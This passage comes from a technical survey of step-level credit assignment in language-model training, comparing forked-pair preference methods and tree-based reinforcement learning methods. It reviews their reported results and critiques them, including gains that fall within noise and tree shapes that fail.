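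Rafailov and colleagues support the credit claim with what they call qualitative evidence from a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. In one summary, they changed a salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position, and both changes stood out in the trained model's token scores. A search experiment tests the scores indirectly. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, rather than one, raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which should not have happened if the scores were accurate values.

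### Step-DPO and Step-Controlled DPO

The best-known methods for building step-level pairs date from 2024. Their models and benchmarks are now far behind the state of the art, but later work still borrows their designs.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build each pair as follows:

1. Have the model solve problems in numbered steps, and keep the solutions with wrong answers.
2. Have a person or GPT-4 check the steps in order and stop at the first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
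3. Sample new continuations from the sound steps before it, keep those that reach the right answer, and take the first step of one as the preferred step.
4. Discard the pair if the preferred step is itself wrong.

DPO then compares just the two steps. In one of their examples, the model has to bring −2505 into the range 0 to 11 by adding multiples of 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides by 12 and finds the remainder, 3.

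Step-DPO raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 1.0 point for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and by 3.0 points for the 72-billion one, using about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. These gains are relative to the same models before preference training, so they don't isolate the effect of localizing the loss. Step-DPO is a form of process supervision applied at the divergence point, because its error labels come from a judge who reads the steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a Step-DPO baseline without that judge, using a process reward model whose labels come from at least eight sampled completions per step.

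In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start from correct solutions instead. They pick a random step and have the model continue from there at a sampling temperature that makes mistakes more likely. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step up to 1.4, because a sudden jump to a high temperature produced gibberish. They repeat this until a continuation ends in a wrong answer, then pair that continuation with the original solution. The loss covers everything after the point where the two solutions diverge, and training mixes these pairs with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions.

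This procedure generates failures without measuring whether the first step after the fork did any harm. Even if every reasonable step at a fork is equally good, the procedure still yields a pair as long as the model eventually fails, which may happen many steps later. The branches also have different continuation policies, because the original solution was sampled at a temperature of 1.

Lu and colleagues did run a useful control, an ordinary DPO baseline with about as many pairs. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent:

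| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO, similar number of pairs | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own fine-tuning | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO scored higher than the baseline in all four comparisons, but by less than one point in two of them. On the full test set of 5,000 problems, the standard error of a gap is about one point if the two scores are independent. MathCoder scored 42.9 when trained on a smaller set of ordinary pairs, so much of the 2.2-point gap for that model comes from the baseline getting worse with more data.

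### Per-step DPO and the eightfold result

The link to reinforcement learning comes from Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. Suppose two steps share a prefix, and the one with advantage $A_1$ beats the one with advantage $A_2$ with probability $\sigma(A_1-A_2)$. Fitting DPO to enough such pairs makes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equal to the advantage plus a constant for the prefix, so

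$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The same policy maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$. This is the objective of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates its own samples and gives more weight to better steps. In the counting problem, with advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, the probability of the right count rises from 50% to 55% at $\beta=1$ and to 88% at $\beta=0.1$.

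The theorem requires the better step to lose fairly often. With a gap of 0.2, it should win only 55% of the comparisons. A trainer who always marks the step with the higher estimated success rate as better discards the size of the gap, so a trivial difference counts as much as a fatal error. *CPL* (2024) addresses this by including the advantage estimates in the loss, on the grounds that gaps vary widely between pairs. *TPO* (2024) instead adjusts each step's reward according to how similar the paired steps are.

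The version that Setlur and colleagues used in most experiments departs from the theorem. For each question, they sample eight wrong solutions and estimate the chance of success after every step. They cut each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest estimate and pair it with a complete correct solution, which may share only the prompt. The loss therefore lowers the probability of the sound steps before the cut as well, and raises the probability of every step in the correct solution. The eightfold result is evidence for cutting a wrong solution at its worst step, but not for comparing solutions that share a prefix.

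The result comes from training DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH. Per-step DPO performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. Pairing right and wrong solutions at random did no better than fine-tuning alone, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent it from doing worse. Per-step DPO reduces the number of problems needed but not the compute, because it estimates a success rate at every step of every wrong solution.

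These estimates count a step as successful if at least one of five continuations succeeds. This makes them less noisy, but it also changes which steps look bad. Success rates of 60% and 40% become 99% and 92%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7. Rates of 10% and 2% become 41% and 10%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 31. The method therefore finds steps from which the model rarely recovers and mostly misses mistakes it often corrects.

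### Successors

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO uses only the first wrong step and depends on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a PRM without human labels and use its scores to weight every step in the chain. This restores credit for later steps but makes the result depend on the PRM's accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, an extension to agents. It changes individual steps of a failed run to find which change prevents the failure, then pairs the validated correction with the original step.

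In direct comparisons, the pivotal-step method of Yu and colleagues scored 1 to 7 points higher than DPO on all seven sets of results. The largest gains were from 20.00% to 26.67%, which would be two more correct answers on a 30-question test. Yu and colleagues also restate the theorem of Setlur and colleagues with the reference model as the continuation policy.

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss itself. Ordinary DPO adds up the differences over all tokens and applies the log-sigmoid once. Their version applies it to each piece of the response and then adds up the results:

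$$L=-\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_\theta(y_{w,i})-\ell_\theta(y_{l,i}))\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{w,i}$ and $y_{l,i}$ are the $i$-th pieces of the two responses. A piece can be a single token, a fixed number of tokens or a fixed fraction of the response.

On four models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, the new loss beat DPO by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and by 1.4 to 3.0 points on MATH500, or 7 to 15 more correct answers out of 500. Oi and colleagues tested nine ways of dividing the responses on the same two benchmarks, and most of the finer divisions beat DPO.

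However, dividing responses into finer pieces can still misplace credit. If the subtraction in the museum pair is one piece and everything after it is another, their margins are 0.4 and 0.2, so the subtraction gets a weight of 0.40 and the rest gets 0.45. The lines with no new error get the larger weight because the model separates them less. The loss treats every piece of the preferred response as better than the piece in the same position in the other response, whatever either contains.

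Their main setting also interferes with prefix cancellation. It divides each response into 256 pieces of nearly equal length, so if the responses differ in length, the boundaries fall at different tokens even inside the shared prefix. Single-token pieces avoid this. A trainer using this loss on forked pairs could also remove the shared prefix first and divide only what follows.

These studies use different models, pairs and amounts of compute, so their gains over DPO don't show which method is best.

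### When the preferred branch becomes less probable

DPO rewards a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The margin can grow even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability, and traces its harmful forms to pairs whose responses are too similar. This is a concern for forked pairs, whose responses are often similar by design.

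A rough calculation shows how the loss can make a shared word less probable when the two branches are similar. Suppose the museum branches both continue with the word "dollars" after the number, and the model gives this word a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.90 after the wrong one. Before the common weight is applied, the loss pushes the word's logit up by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the preferred branch and down by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 in the other. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the pushes add up to about −0.05, and the word becomes less probable in both. The deciding digit doesn't have this problem in the same calculation because both candidates follow exactly the same text, so the loss raises the preferred digit's logit and lowers the other's.

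Some decline in the probability of the preferred responses is normal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, over text the reference writes, the average log-ratio between any new model and the reference equals minus the KL divergence between them, so it can't be positive. Many trainers first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, and those responses must then lose probability on average as DPO moves the model away from the reference. The decline is dangerous when the lost probability goes to harmful responses. In experiments that trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that probability could move from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning.

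Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, introduced DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference model. The penalty depends on the response's total, so a large gain at the deciding digit can hide losses on later tokens.
- Pal and colleagues also paired the right and wrong responses that differed most in wording. According to Setlur and colleagues, this did somewhat better than standard DPO but worse than their per-step method.
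- *Unintentional Unalignment* scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the harmful shift in the refusal experiments.
- With the piecewise loss of Oi and colleagues, the probability of preferred responses rose during training while that of rejected ones fell, especially with finer pieces.

The two remedies that favour dissimilar pairs conflict with the reason for branching. Filtering out similar pairs could remove the cleanest comparisons, in which two branches differ by a single digit. Cutting the branches soon after the deciding step would keep the comparison and remove most of the near-duplicate text. The calculation above supports cutting them there, but it assumes the logits can move independently. In a real network they share parameters, so training can still lower the probability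 of the preferred step.

The source of the preferred step also matters. Lai and colleagues found that steps written by the model itself worked better than corrections by people or GPT-4. The model gives outside corrections a very low probability, and they argue that the gradient is then too weak to raise it much.

### Pairs that go out of date

A stored pair records which branch was better for the model that completed the branches. Suppose an early model can solve a problem by listing all the cases, which works 60% of the time, or by using a formula, which works only 40% of the time because the model often makes algebra mistakes. The pair marks listing as better. After more training, the formula works 90% of the time and listing still works 60%, but training on the old pair still pushes the model toward listing.

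DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs, so it can't detect the change. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists this dependence on fixed data among the method's main limitations, because the model can't use its own new samples to find better responses. The obvious remedy is to generate new pairs periodically, which requires new continuations for every fork.

Setlur and colleagues tried a fully refreshed version on a toy problem. The model had to write a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard choice was the first node after the centre. At every training step, they sampled new graphs and re-estimated the advantages under the current model. Test error fell sharply when they started from an undertrained or well-timed checkpoint. When they started from a checkpoint that had memorized its training data, the method did no better than further fine-tuning,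 because the estimates no longer identified the hard choice. They didn't test stale pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure what refreshing contributed.

Refreshing can also reinforce a mistake. If nearly all of the model's continuations include the same irrelevant step and still reach the right answer, a small sample may overestimate that step's advantage. Training then makes the step more common, which raises the next estimate. Setlur and colleagues cite this feedback loop as a reason to keep the estimation error low.

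### Preference signal near the start

In ordinary preference data, the responses usually diverge near the first token, and much of the useful signal appears soon afterwards. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in each pair to a fraction of their length and ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, after correcting for length:

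| Part of each response used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.5% |
| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

Training on half the text worked as well as training on all of it. In a separate DPO-trained model, the difference from the reference model was also largest in the first tokens and shrank later in the response. Reward models showed a similar pattern on average, but with large shifts in individual categories. On one dataset, cutting responses in half left the total score at 75.9%, while accuracy fell by nearly 8 points on chat and rose by 7 on reasoning. Qi and colleagues warn that training on early tokens may improve benchmark scores without matching what people want from the whole response.

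*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method by cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. With DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose on all four models, with the largest gain from 13.9% to 29.5% and the smallest from 78.4% to 79.7%. On another benchmark, the score of one of these models fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

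Their proof assumes that the two cut responses have nearly equal expected future rewards. With a single reward at the end, the branches would then be equally promising and there would be nothing to learn. But the identity from Rafailov and colleagues makes this assumption unnecessary, since the log-ratios already include the value of the last prefix. The method does need the label on the complete responses to hold for the cut ones. Xiao and colleagues checked this by completing the cut responses and scoring them with a reward model, and the ranking stayed the same in 91% to 98% of cases.

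These experiments used mostly chat data, and truncating long reasoning chains the same way could make a pair useless for training. In the olympiad-level failures that Yang and colleagues examined, most first errors came after the 50th step, so keeping only the start of each response could remove the error and leave two sound openings with opposite labels. A forked pair is safer to shorten because the deciding step comes right after the shared prefix, as long as the trainer has found the right fork and measures the kept length from there.

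## Training on branched groups with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids stale pairs because the current model writes new branches before every update. It can also use the size of the difference between two branches, whereas DPO uses only which one was better. Most methods share four steps:

1. Sample the responses to a prompt as a tree, so that several of them share a prefix and diverge at a fork.
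2. Score each finished response, or leaf, with the verifier. Give every segment between forks the average reward of the leaves that pass through it.
3. Subtract the average reward at the fork where the segment starts. Some methods subtract the average of the sibling segments instead.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token in the segment.

### A tree with two forks and eight leaves

In the counting problem, the right count is 42. Suppose the model writes eight responses that first diverge at the count, and those with the wrong count diverge again when some of them correct it:

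```
Prompt and opening lines                5 of 8 right
├── A: "58 − 17 + 1 = 42"               3 of 4 right
└── B: "58 − 17 = 41"                   2 of 4 right
    ├── B1: corrects the count to 42    2 of 2 right
    └── B2: carries on with 41          0 of 2 right
```

The table compares the tree's credit with the credit GRPO would give the same eight responses. Both columns leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

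| Segment | Average reward | Tree credit | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.375 in three responses, −0.625 in one |
| B | 0.50 | −0.125 | +0.375 in two responses, −0.625 in two |
| B1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.375 in both |
| B2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.625 in both |
| Ending of a right response after A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| Ending of the wrong response after A | 0 | −0.75 | −0.625 |
| Endings after B1 | 1 | 0 | +0.375 |
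| Endings after B2 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 |

GRPO rewards the miscount in the two responses that correct it, and it penalizes the correct count in the one response that fails later. The tree gives each line a single score with the right sign. The tree credits along any path add up to the GRPO credit, which GRPO applies to every segment on the path. For a corrected response, the sum is −0.125 + 0.50 + 0 = 0.375.

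The difference is also smaller than it looks. The line with 42 occurs in four responses, and its four GRPO scores average +0.125, which equals its tree credit. Plain GRPO on the leaves of a tree therefore gives that line the same total credit, as long as each response keeps the shared line. Much of the benefit comes from sampling several responses through the same line, regardless of the formula used to compute credit.

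*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replaces each token's GRPO score with the average score of all leaves that share the token, and does not subtract anything at the forks. Its printed objective adds this average once for every response that contains the token. The sum equals what plain GRPO would give on the same tree, so the two updates differ only when clipping takes effect.

TreeAdv also forces the branches at a fork to begin with different tokens, which can distort the averages. Suppose the model writes the right digit 95% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, but always fails after the wrong digit. The value of the prefix is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With one branch per digit and equal weights, the estimate is 0.40, so the text before the fork receives too little credit because of an error the model makes 5% of the time. Weighting the branches by their probabilities would fix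 this.

### Continuations in place of a value network

Modern versions of this idea date from 2024. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) replaces PPO's value network with sampling and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. At every step boundary in a response, it samples $K$ continuations from the current model (nine by default) and uses their average reward as the estimated value. The model never trains on these continuations. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased even with $K=1$.

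They argue against value networks by comparing the networks' predictions with a reference value for each step, estimated from 256 continuations. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the value network's predictions started out poor and improved until about 65% were within 0.05 of the reference. VinePPO's estimates were that close 70% to 90% of the time. The network's error grew as a solution went on, while the error of the sampled estimates shrank, because the model becomes more predictable near the end. Yet the network explained between 0.7 and 0.9 of the variance in the rewards, which is a standard measure of fit, so a trainer who checked only that measure would not notice the problem.

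The better estimates led to better models. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.0% with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. RhoMath 1.1B reached 23.0%, 18.1% and 17.8%, respectively, and still reached 19.9% when VinePPO used a single continuation per step.

Every method trained on 64 responses per problem, but the methods did not generate the same number of tokens. For a ten-step solution, VinePPO's nine continuations from each of nine intermediate points add about as much text as 40 full responses. Running time is a fairer measure. With the larger model, a VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times sooner. With the smaller model, an iteration took up to five times as long, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 3 times sooner.

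*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and others, 2024) proposes process advantage verifiers, which are PRMs that predict a step's advantage under a separate policy, called the prover. The continuations therefore measure the prover's success rather than that of the policy being trained. Training adds the predicted advantage, multiplied by a weight, to the credit from the final reward.

The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. In the counting problem, the gap between the two steps vanishes for a solver that always repairs the wrong count and triples for one that never does. A prover that never solves the problem would also show no gap. A weaker prover can therefore give a clearer signal than the model in training, as long as it sometimes succeeds. But its scores measure what helps the prover, so a good step that only the stronger model can exploit gets too little credit. The guarantee for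 summed advantages under another policy also doesn't cover the score of an individual step. And because a learned model produces the scores, training can exploit that model's mistakes.

### Training on the branches themselves

VinePPO discards its continuations once the verifier has scored them, while later methods also train on them. Segment policy optimization, from 2025, has a version of each kind. According to *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one estimates values at the boundaries between segments from separate continuations, and the other reuses the samples from a branching tree for training.

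Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to agents that answer questions with a search engine. A node of the tree in their method, Tree-GRPO, is one complete step: a thought, a search and its results. For each question, the model first writes $M$ separate responses, which become $M$ trees. The trainer picks $N$ random steps in each tree and has the model write a new ending from each, and it can repeat this $L$ times. A new ending costs about half as much as a full response on average, so the total cost in full responses is about

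$$M\left(1+\frac{LN}{2}\right).$$

With two trees and one round of two new endings each, six responses cost as much as four separate ones.

Each response then gets the sum of two GRPO scores, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all responses to the question. This sum applies to every token in the response, including the shared prefix. Credit becomes local only because the scores within a tree add up to zero, so their effects on text shared by all of the tree's responses approximately cancel. The cancellation is inexact because the objective divides each response's contribution by its length, which makes a shared token count for more in a short response than in a long one.

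### The link to step-level preference learning

Ji and colleagues argue that the within-tree part of their objective has the same gradient form as step-level DPO. Their proof assumes that from a given prefix the model can write only two continuations. One earns a reward of 1 and has probability $p$, and the other earns 0 and has probability $1-p$. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the DPO gradient is

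$$(1-p)\big[\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)\big].$$

In the within-tree objective, the baseline is $p$, so the advantages are $1-p$ for the successful continuation and $-p$ for the other. Weighting each by its probability gives

$$p(1-p)\big[\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)\big].$$

The brackets are identical, and only the factors in front differ.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption. When the two probabilities add up to 1, the bracket equals $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so the within-tree gradient is $\nabla p$ and the DPO gradient is $\nabla\log p$. The within-tree objective therefore maximizes the chance of success, while DPO maximizes its logarithm. The DPO gradient is larger by a factor of $1/p$, which matters most on hard problems. If the chance of success is 1%, it is 100 times larger.

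The proof also relies on several approximations:

- A language model can write countless continuations from a prefix. The proof treats the probability of one successful continuation as the total chance of success.
- Actual DPO measures probabilities relative to a reference model.
- Tree-GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would change the factor from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and it clips the update.
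- The baseline in the proof is the exact chance of success at one fork. The algorithm uses the average of a few leaves from the whole tree, which may have diverged at different forks, and adds a second score across trees.

The two methods do push in similar directions, but the argument gives no reason to expect Tree-GRPO to perform like step-level DPO.

### Results for agents

Tree-GRPO is one of the few methods that have been compared at roughly equal numbers of generated tokens and tool calls. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions that require several searches. The budget per question is measured in full responses, and the last column shows the best tree shape that Ji and colleagues tried.

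| Budget | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Each of these results is a single figure, with no spread across training seeds. One of the four question sets has only 125 questions but counts for a quarter of the average. At a budget of 4, the gain was 7.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1.4 for a 7-billion model and 3.5 for a 14-billion model. On questions that need only one search, the 7-billion model did slightly better with GSPO, at 52.5% against 52.2%. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares probabilities over the whole response.

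Part of the gain comes from getting more responses from the same sampling budget. At a budget of 4, scoring tree-sampled responses only against the whole group gave 33.8% accuracy, two points above GRPO. Adding the within-tree score raised this to 36.8%. When Ji and colleagues branched at random tokens instead of between complete steps, accuracy fell to 22.2%, well below GRPO. Branching inside a search query mostly produces a reworded query, so the comparison measures little.

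An independent test by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) was less favourable. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, they trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Their own method, TriGRPO, dates from November 2026 and chooses its forks using a bank of successful attempts at the current task, rather than at random. When another attempt reaches a state that a successful one visited and is about to take a different action, the trainer adds a branch that takes the successful attempt's action and then lets the model continue.

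They prove that the average gain from such a replacement is the spread of advantages divided by the value of the prefix, $S(s)/V(s)$. The gain is 0.12/0.70 = 0.17 at the museum fork but only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in the counting problem. The formula applies when the action comes from a randomly chosen success, but their code gives priority to the success that needed the fewest further steps.

The results are averages over three seeds, with the number of tokens generated by the time the 7-billion model reached its best score:

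| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 0.376 billion |
| Tree-GRPO | 86.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 0.491 billion |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 0.265 billion |
| TriGRPO | 88.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.319 billion |

With the largest model, random branching gave no gain over GRPO and used 31% more tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that random branches from a stronger model mostly repeat what it would have done anyway. GiGPO, which compares attempts that happen to pass through the same state, did much better without added branches. Each score is the best of 31 checkpoints on the same 128 test tasks, so the scores are somewhat too high. A difference of three points is about four tasks. In a run with a model from another family, GiGPO scored 87.5% and TriGRPO 84.4%.

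TriGRPO also gains more from a second signal than from credit at the fork. This signal compares each attempt with the model's past success on the same task and on tasks of the same type, and applies the result to the whole attempt. With the 3-billion-parameter model, removing this signal lowered performance by 11.9 points, while removing the fork credit lowered it by 4.0. The fork credit applies only to what the model does after the deciding action, and the model learns the deciding action itself only by imitation.

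TriGRPO also scored higher than Tree-GRPO on search questions, but that comparison is weaker. The baseline accuracies for GRPO, GSPO and Tree-GRPO are almost identical to those Ji and colleagues published for agents that could make at most three tool calls. Zhao and colleagues trained agents that had ten steps, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

### Results for reasoning

The evidence for branching in mathematics is mixed. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 16 finished responses per problem, either separate or arranged in four trees, and averaged accuracy over ten benchmarks:

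| Model | Untrained | Standard training | The same with TreeAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, GRPO | 49.9% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, GRPO | 59.6% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, GRPO | 57.5% | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSPO | 16.6% | 25.8% | 26.3% |

For the same number of responses, the trees need fewer tokens because their responses share prefixes. Cao and colleagues emphasize a different saving, in the length of the trained model's answers, which fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode but rose in some other settings. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its scores on the ten test benchmarks, so differences of half a point mean little. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode did better without either kind of training.

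ForkGRPO, from October 2026, offers the best-controlled comparison, though on an unusual kind of model. Jia and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such models start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in gradually, in any order, but Jia and colleagues had LLaDA-8B fill them in from left to right, which makes its prefixes resemble those of an ordinary model.

For each problem, ForkGRPO has the model write eight responses and picks three forks in the first one, at uncertain positions just after a sentence or line ends. The model then writes eight continuations from each fork. ForkGRPO compares the results within each group of eight, as GRPO does. It also credits each segment between neighbouring forks in the first response with the difference in the forks' average rewards, and shrinks small differences toward zero because they are mostly noise.

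In one experiment, Jia and colleagues started every run from the same trained model and gave it ten more updates. The figures are accuracies on GSM8K with the standard deviation over five seeds:

| Training | Responses per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 | 88.81 ± 0.53% |
| GRPO | 32 | 89.14 ± 0.38% |
| Forks, comparison within groups only | 32 | 89.69 ± 0.21% |
| Forks, segment credit only | 32 | 89.45 ± 0.29% |
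| Forks, both signals | 32 | 90.31 ± 0.06% |

Forking with both signals beat GRPO by 1.2 points when each used 32 responses, and it generated 19% to 28% fewer tokens. The gain is well above the spread between seeds, but it comes from easy problems and responses of only 256 tokens. Full training runs gave gains of 0.4 to 1.2 points on four benchmarks. Each was a single run, and the gain of 0.6 points on 500 competition problems is three more correct answers.

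### How often whole-response credit has the wrong sign

Jia and colleagues also used the forks to check how often a whole-response score has the wrong sign for a segment. Over the first ten training steps on GSM8K, they found the following:

- In responses that failed, 8% to 38% of segments had raised the estimated chance of success. GRPO would penalize them.
- In responses that succeeded, 1% to 5% of segments had lowered it. GRPO would reward them.
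- Of the responses to which GRPO gave no credit at all, 3% to 17% contained at least one segment that changed the estimate.

Each estimate comes from only eight continuations. In a separate check, a segment's credit had the same sign with eight continuations as with 32 in 92.3% of cases. The eight were a subset of the 32, so agreement with a fresh sample would be lower. Errors of this size could explain all of the wrong signs in successful responses, but probably not the 38% in failed ones. The measurements also come from a diffusion language model on short solutions, and the rates could be quite different for long reasoning chains from ordinary models.

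Because GRPO's credit is still right on average, these wrong signs are a measure of the noise that training has to average out.

### When branching fails

Sibling responses share a prefix, so their outcomes are correlated, and eight responses from two prefixes can give a much less precise estimate of the model's success rate on a problem than eight independent ones. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two responses from the same prefix then have a correlation of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. With four responses per prefix, the variance of the average is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.9 times that of independent samples, so the eight responses give a less precise estimate than three independent ones would. If the two success rates are 60% and 40%, the correlation is only 0.04 and little precision is lost.

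Sharing too much therefore hurts performance. At a budget of 16, Ji and colleagues got 37.3% from four trees with five extra endings each, but 35.3% from two trees with eleven each. The best balance depends on the model. Cao and colleagues found that a single tree worked best for an instruction-tuned model, while a base model needed four trees and stopped improving early with one.

Small trees can also make training collapse, as happened when Tree-GRPO used only the within-tree score with two trees of three leaves each. Ji and colleagues attribute the collapse to the noisy baseline. With three leaves and right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct answer always scores +1.41 and the two wrong ones −0.71, with the signs reversed for a single wrong answer. One lucky answer therefore causes a large update however hard the question is. With seven leaves per tree, training on the same score reached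 34.6%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO at the same budget.

Another common failure is that every leaf in a group gets the same reward. If the chance of success from a prefix is 2%, eight continuations all fail 85% of the time, and the comparison gives no credit. At 98%, they all succeed just as often, with the same result. This happens more at later forks because the outcome is often already settled. A faster version of ForkGRPO limits the waste by writing four continuations first and adding four more only if the rewards differ. This cut generation time by a factor of 1.76, with accuracy on GSM8K at 90.3% instead of 90.4%. However, stopping after four introduces a small bias. At a success rate of 10%, four continuations all fail about two times in three, and the estimate then stays at zero.

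When the model nearly always fails, more branches from the same model add little. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore take some branches from another model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes the first 50 tokens of a solution. Qwen also writes the next eight tokens in two branches, while Gemma-3-4B, a weaker model, writes them in six others. Qwen then finishes every solution. The update applies only to those eight tokens, so credit is far more local than in the tree methods. On problems that Qwen had failed in four attempts, a branch from another model raised the share solved within eight attempts from 18.1% to 23.2%.

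After training, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with the same sampling budget and 58.3% before training. But the update is no longer an unbiased policy gradient. A full correction for text from another model would give almost no weight to a branch that Qwen was very unlikely to write. Wang and colleagues dampen the correction, so the weights always stay between 0.55 and 1.82.

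Long shared prefixes can also dominate the update. If eight responses share a 5,000-token prefix and each adds 500 tokens, storing them as full responses takes 44,000 tokens, of which 40,000 are copies of the prefix. The updates from these copies largely cancel when the baseline is exact, but any error in the baseline shifts the same 5,000 tokens in the same direction eight times. ForkGRPO avoids this by leaving the prefix out of the comparison within each group.

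An experiment with TriGRPO suggests that even correctly averaged credit can do harm when applied to the shared prefix. By default, TriGRPO applies a branch's credit only to tokens after the fork. When Zhao and colleagues also gave the shared prefix the average result of its continuations, success on ALFWorld fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. Shuffling these averages among the prefixes, which removes any information about which prefix was good, gave 87.5%, so the real averages did hardly better than shuffled ones. The 5.5-point drop is about seven tasks, so the estimate is rough, but the result matters because the second step of the standard algorithm is to average leaf rewards upward.

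## Whether outcome data can replace step labels in theory

Branch credit uses only final rewards, so its quality depends on how much can be inferred from them about individual steps. Theorists study this by comparing how many chains a learner needs when it is given only each chain's total reward with how many it needs when it is given a reward for every step. The two numbers are close in some results and differ exponentially in others.

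### When total rewards are enough

Jia and colleagues, who also proved that advantages can serve as step rewards, consider a learner with a fixed collection of $n$ trajectories. A trajectory is a complete run of $H$ states and actions, such as a reasoning chain. Its total reward $R$ is the sum of $H$ step rewards that the learner never sees. Their method works as follows:

1. On half of the data, find the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums come closest to the observed totals, by minimizing $\sum\big(\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h)-R\big)^2$.
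2. Use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
3. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm that needs step rewards.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is then close to its true value $J(\pi)$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}.$$

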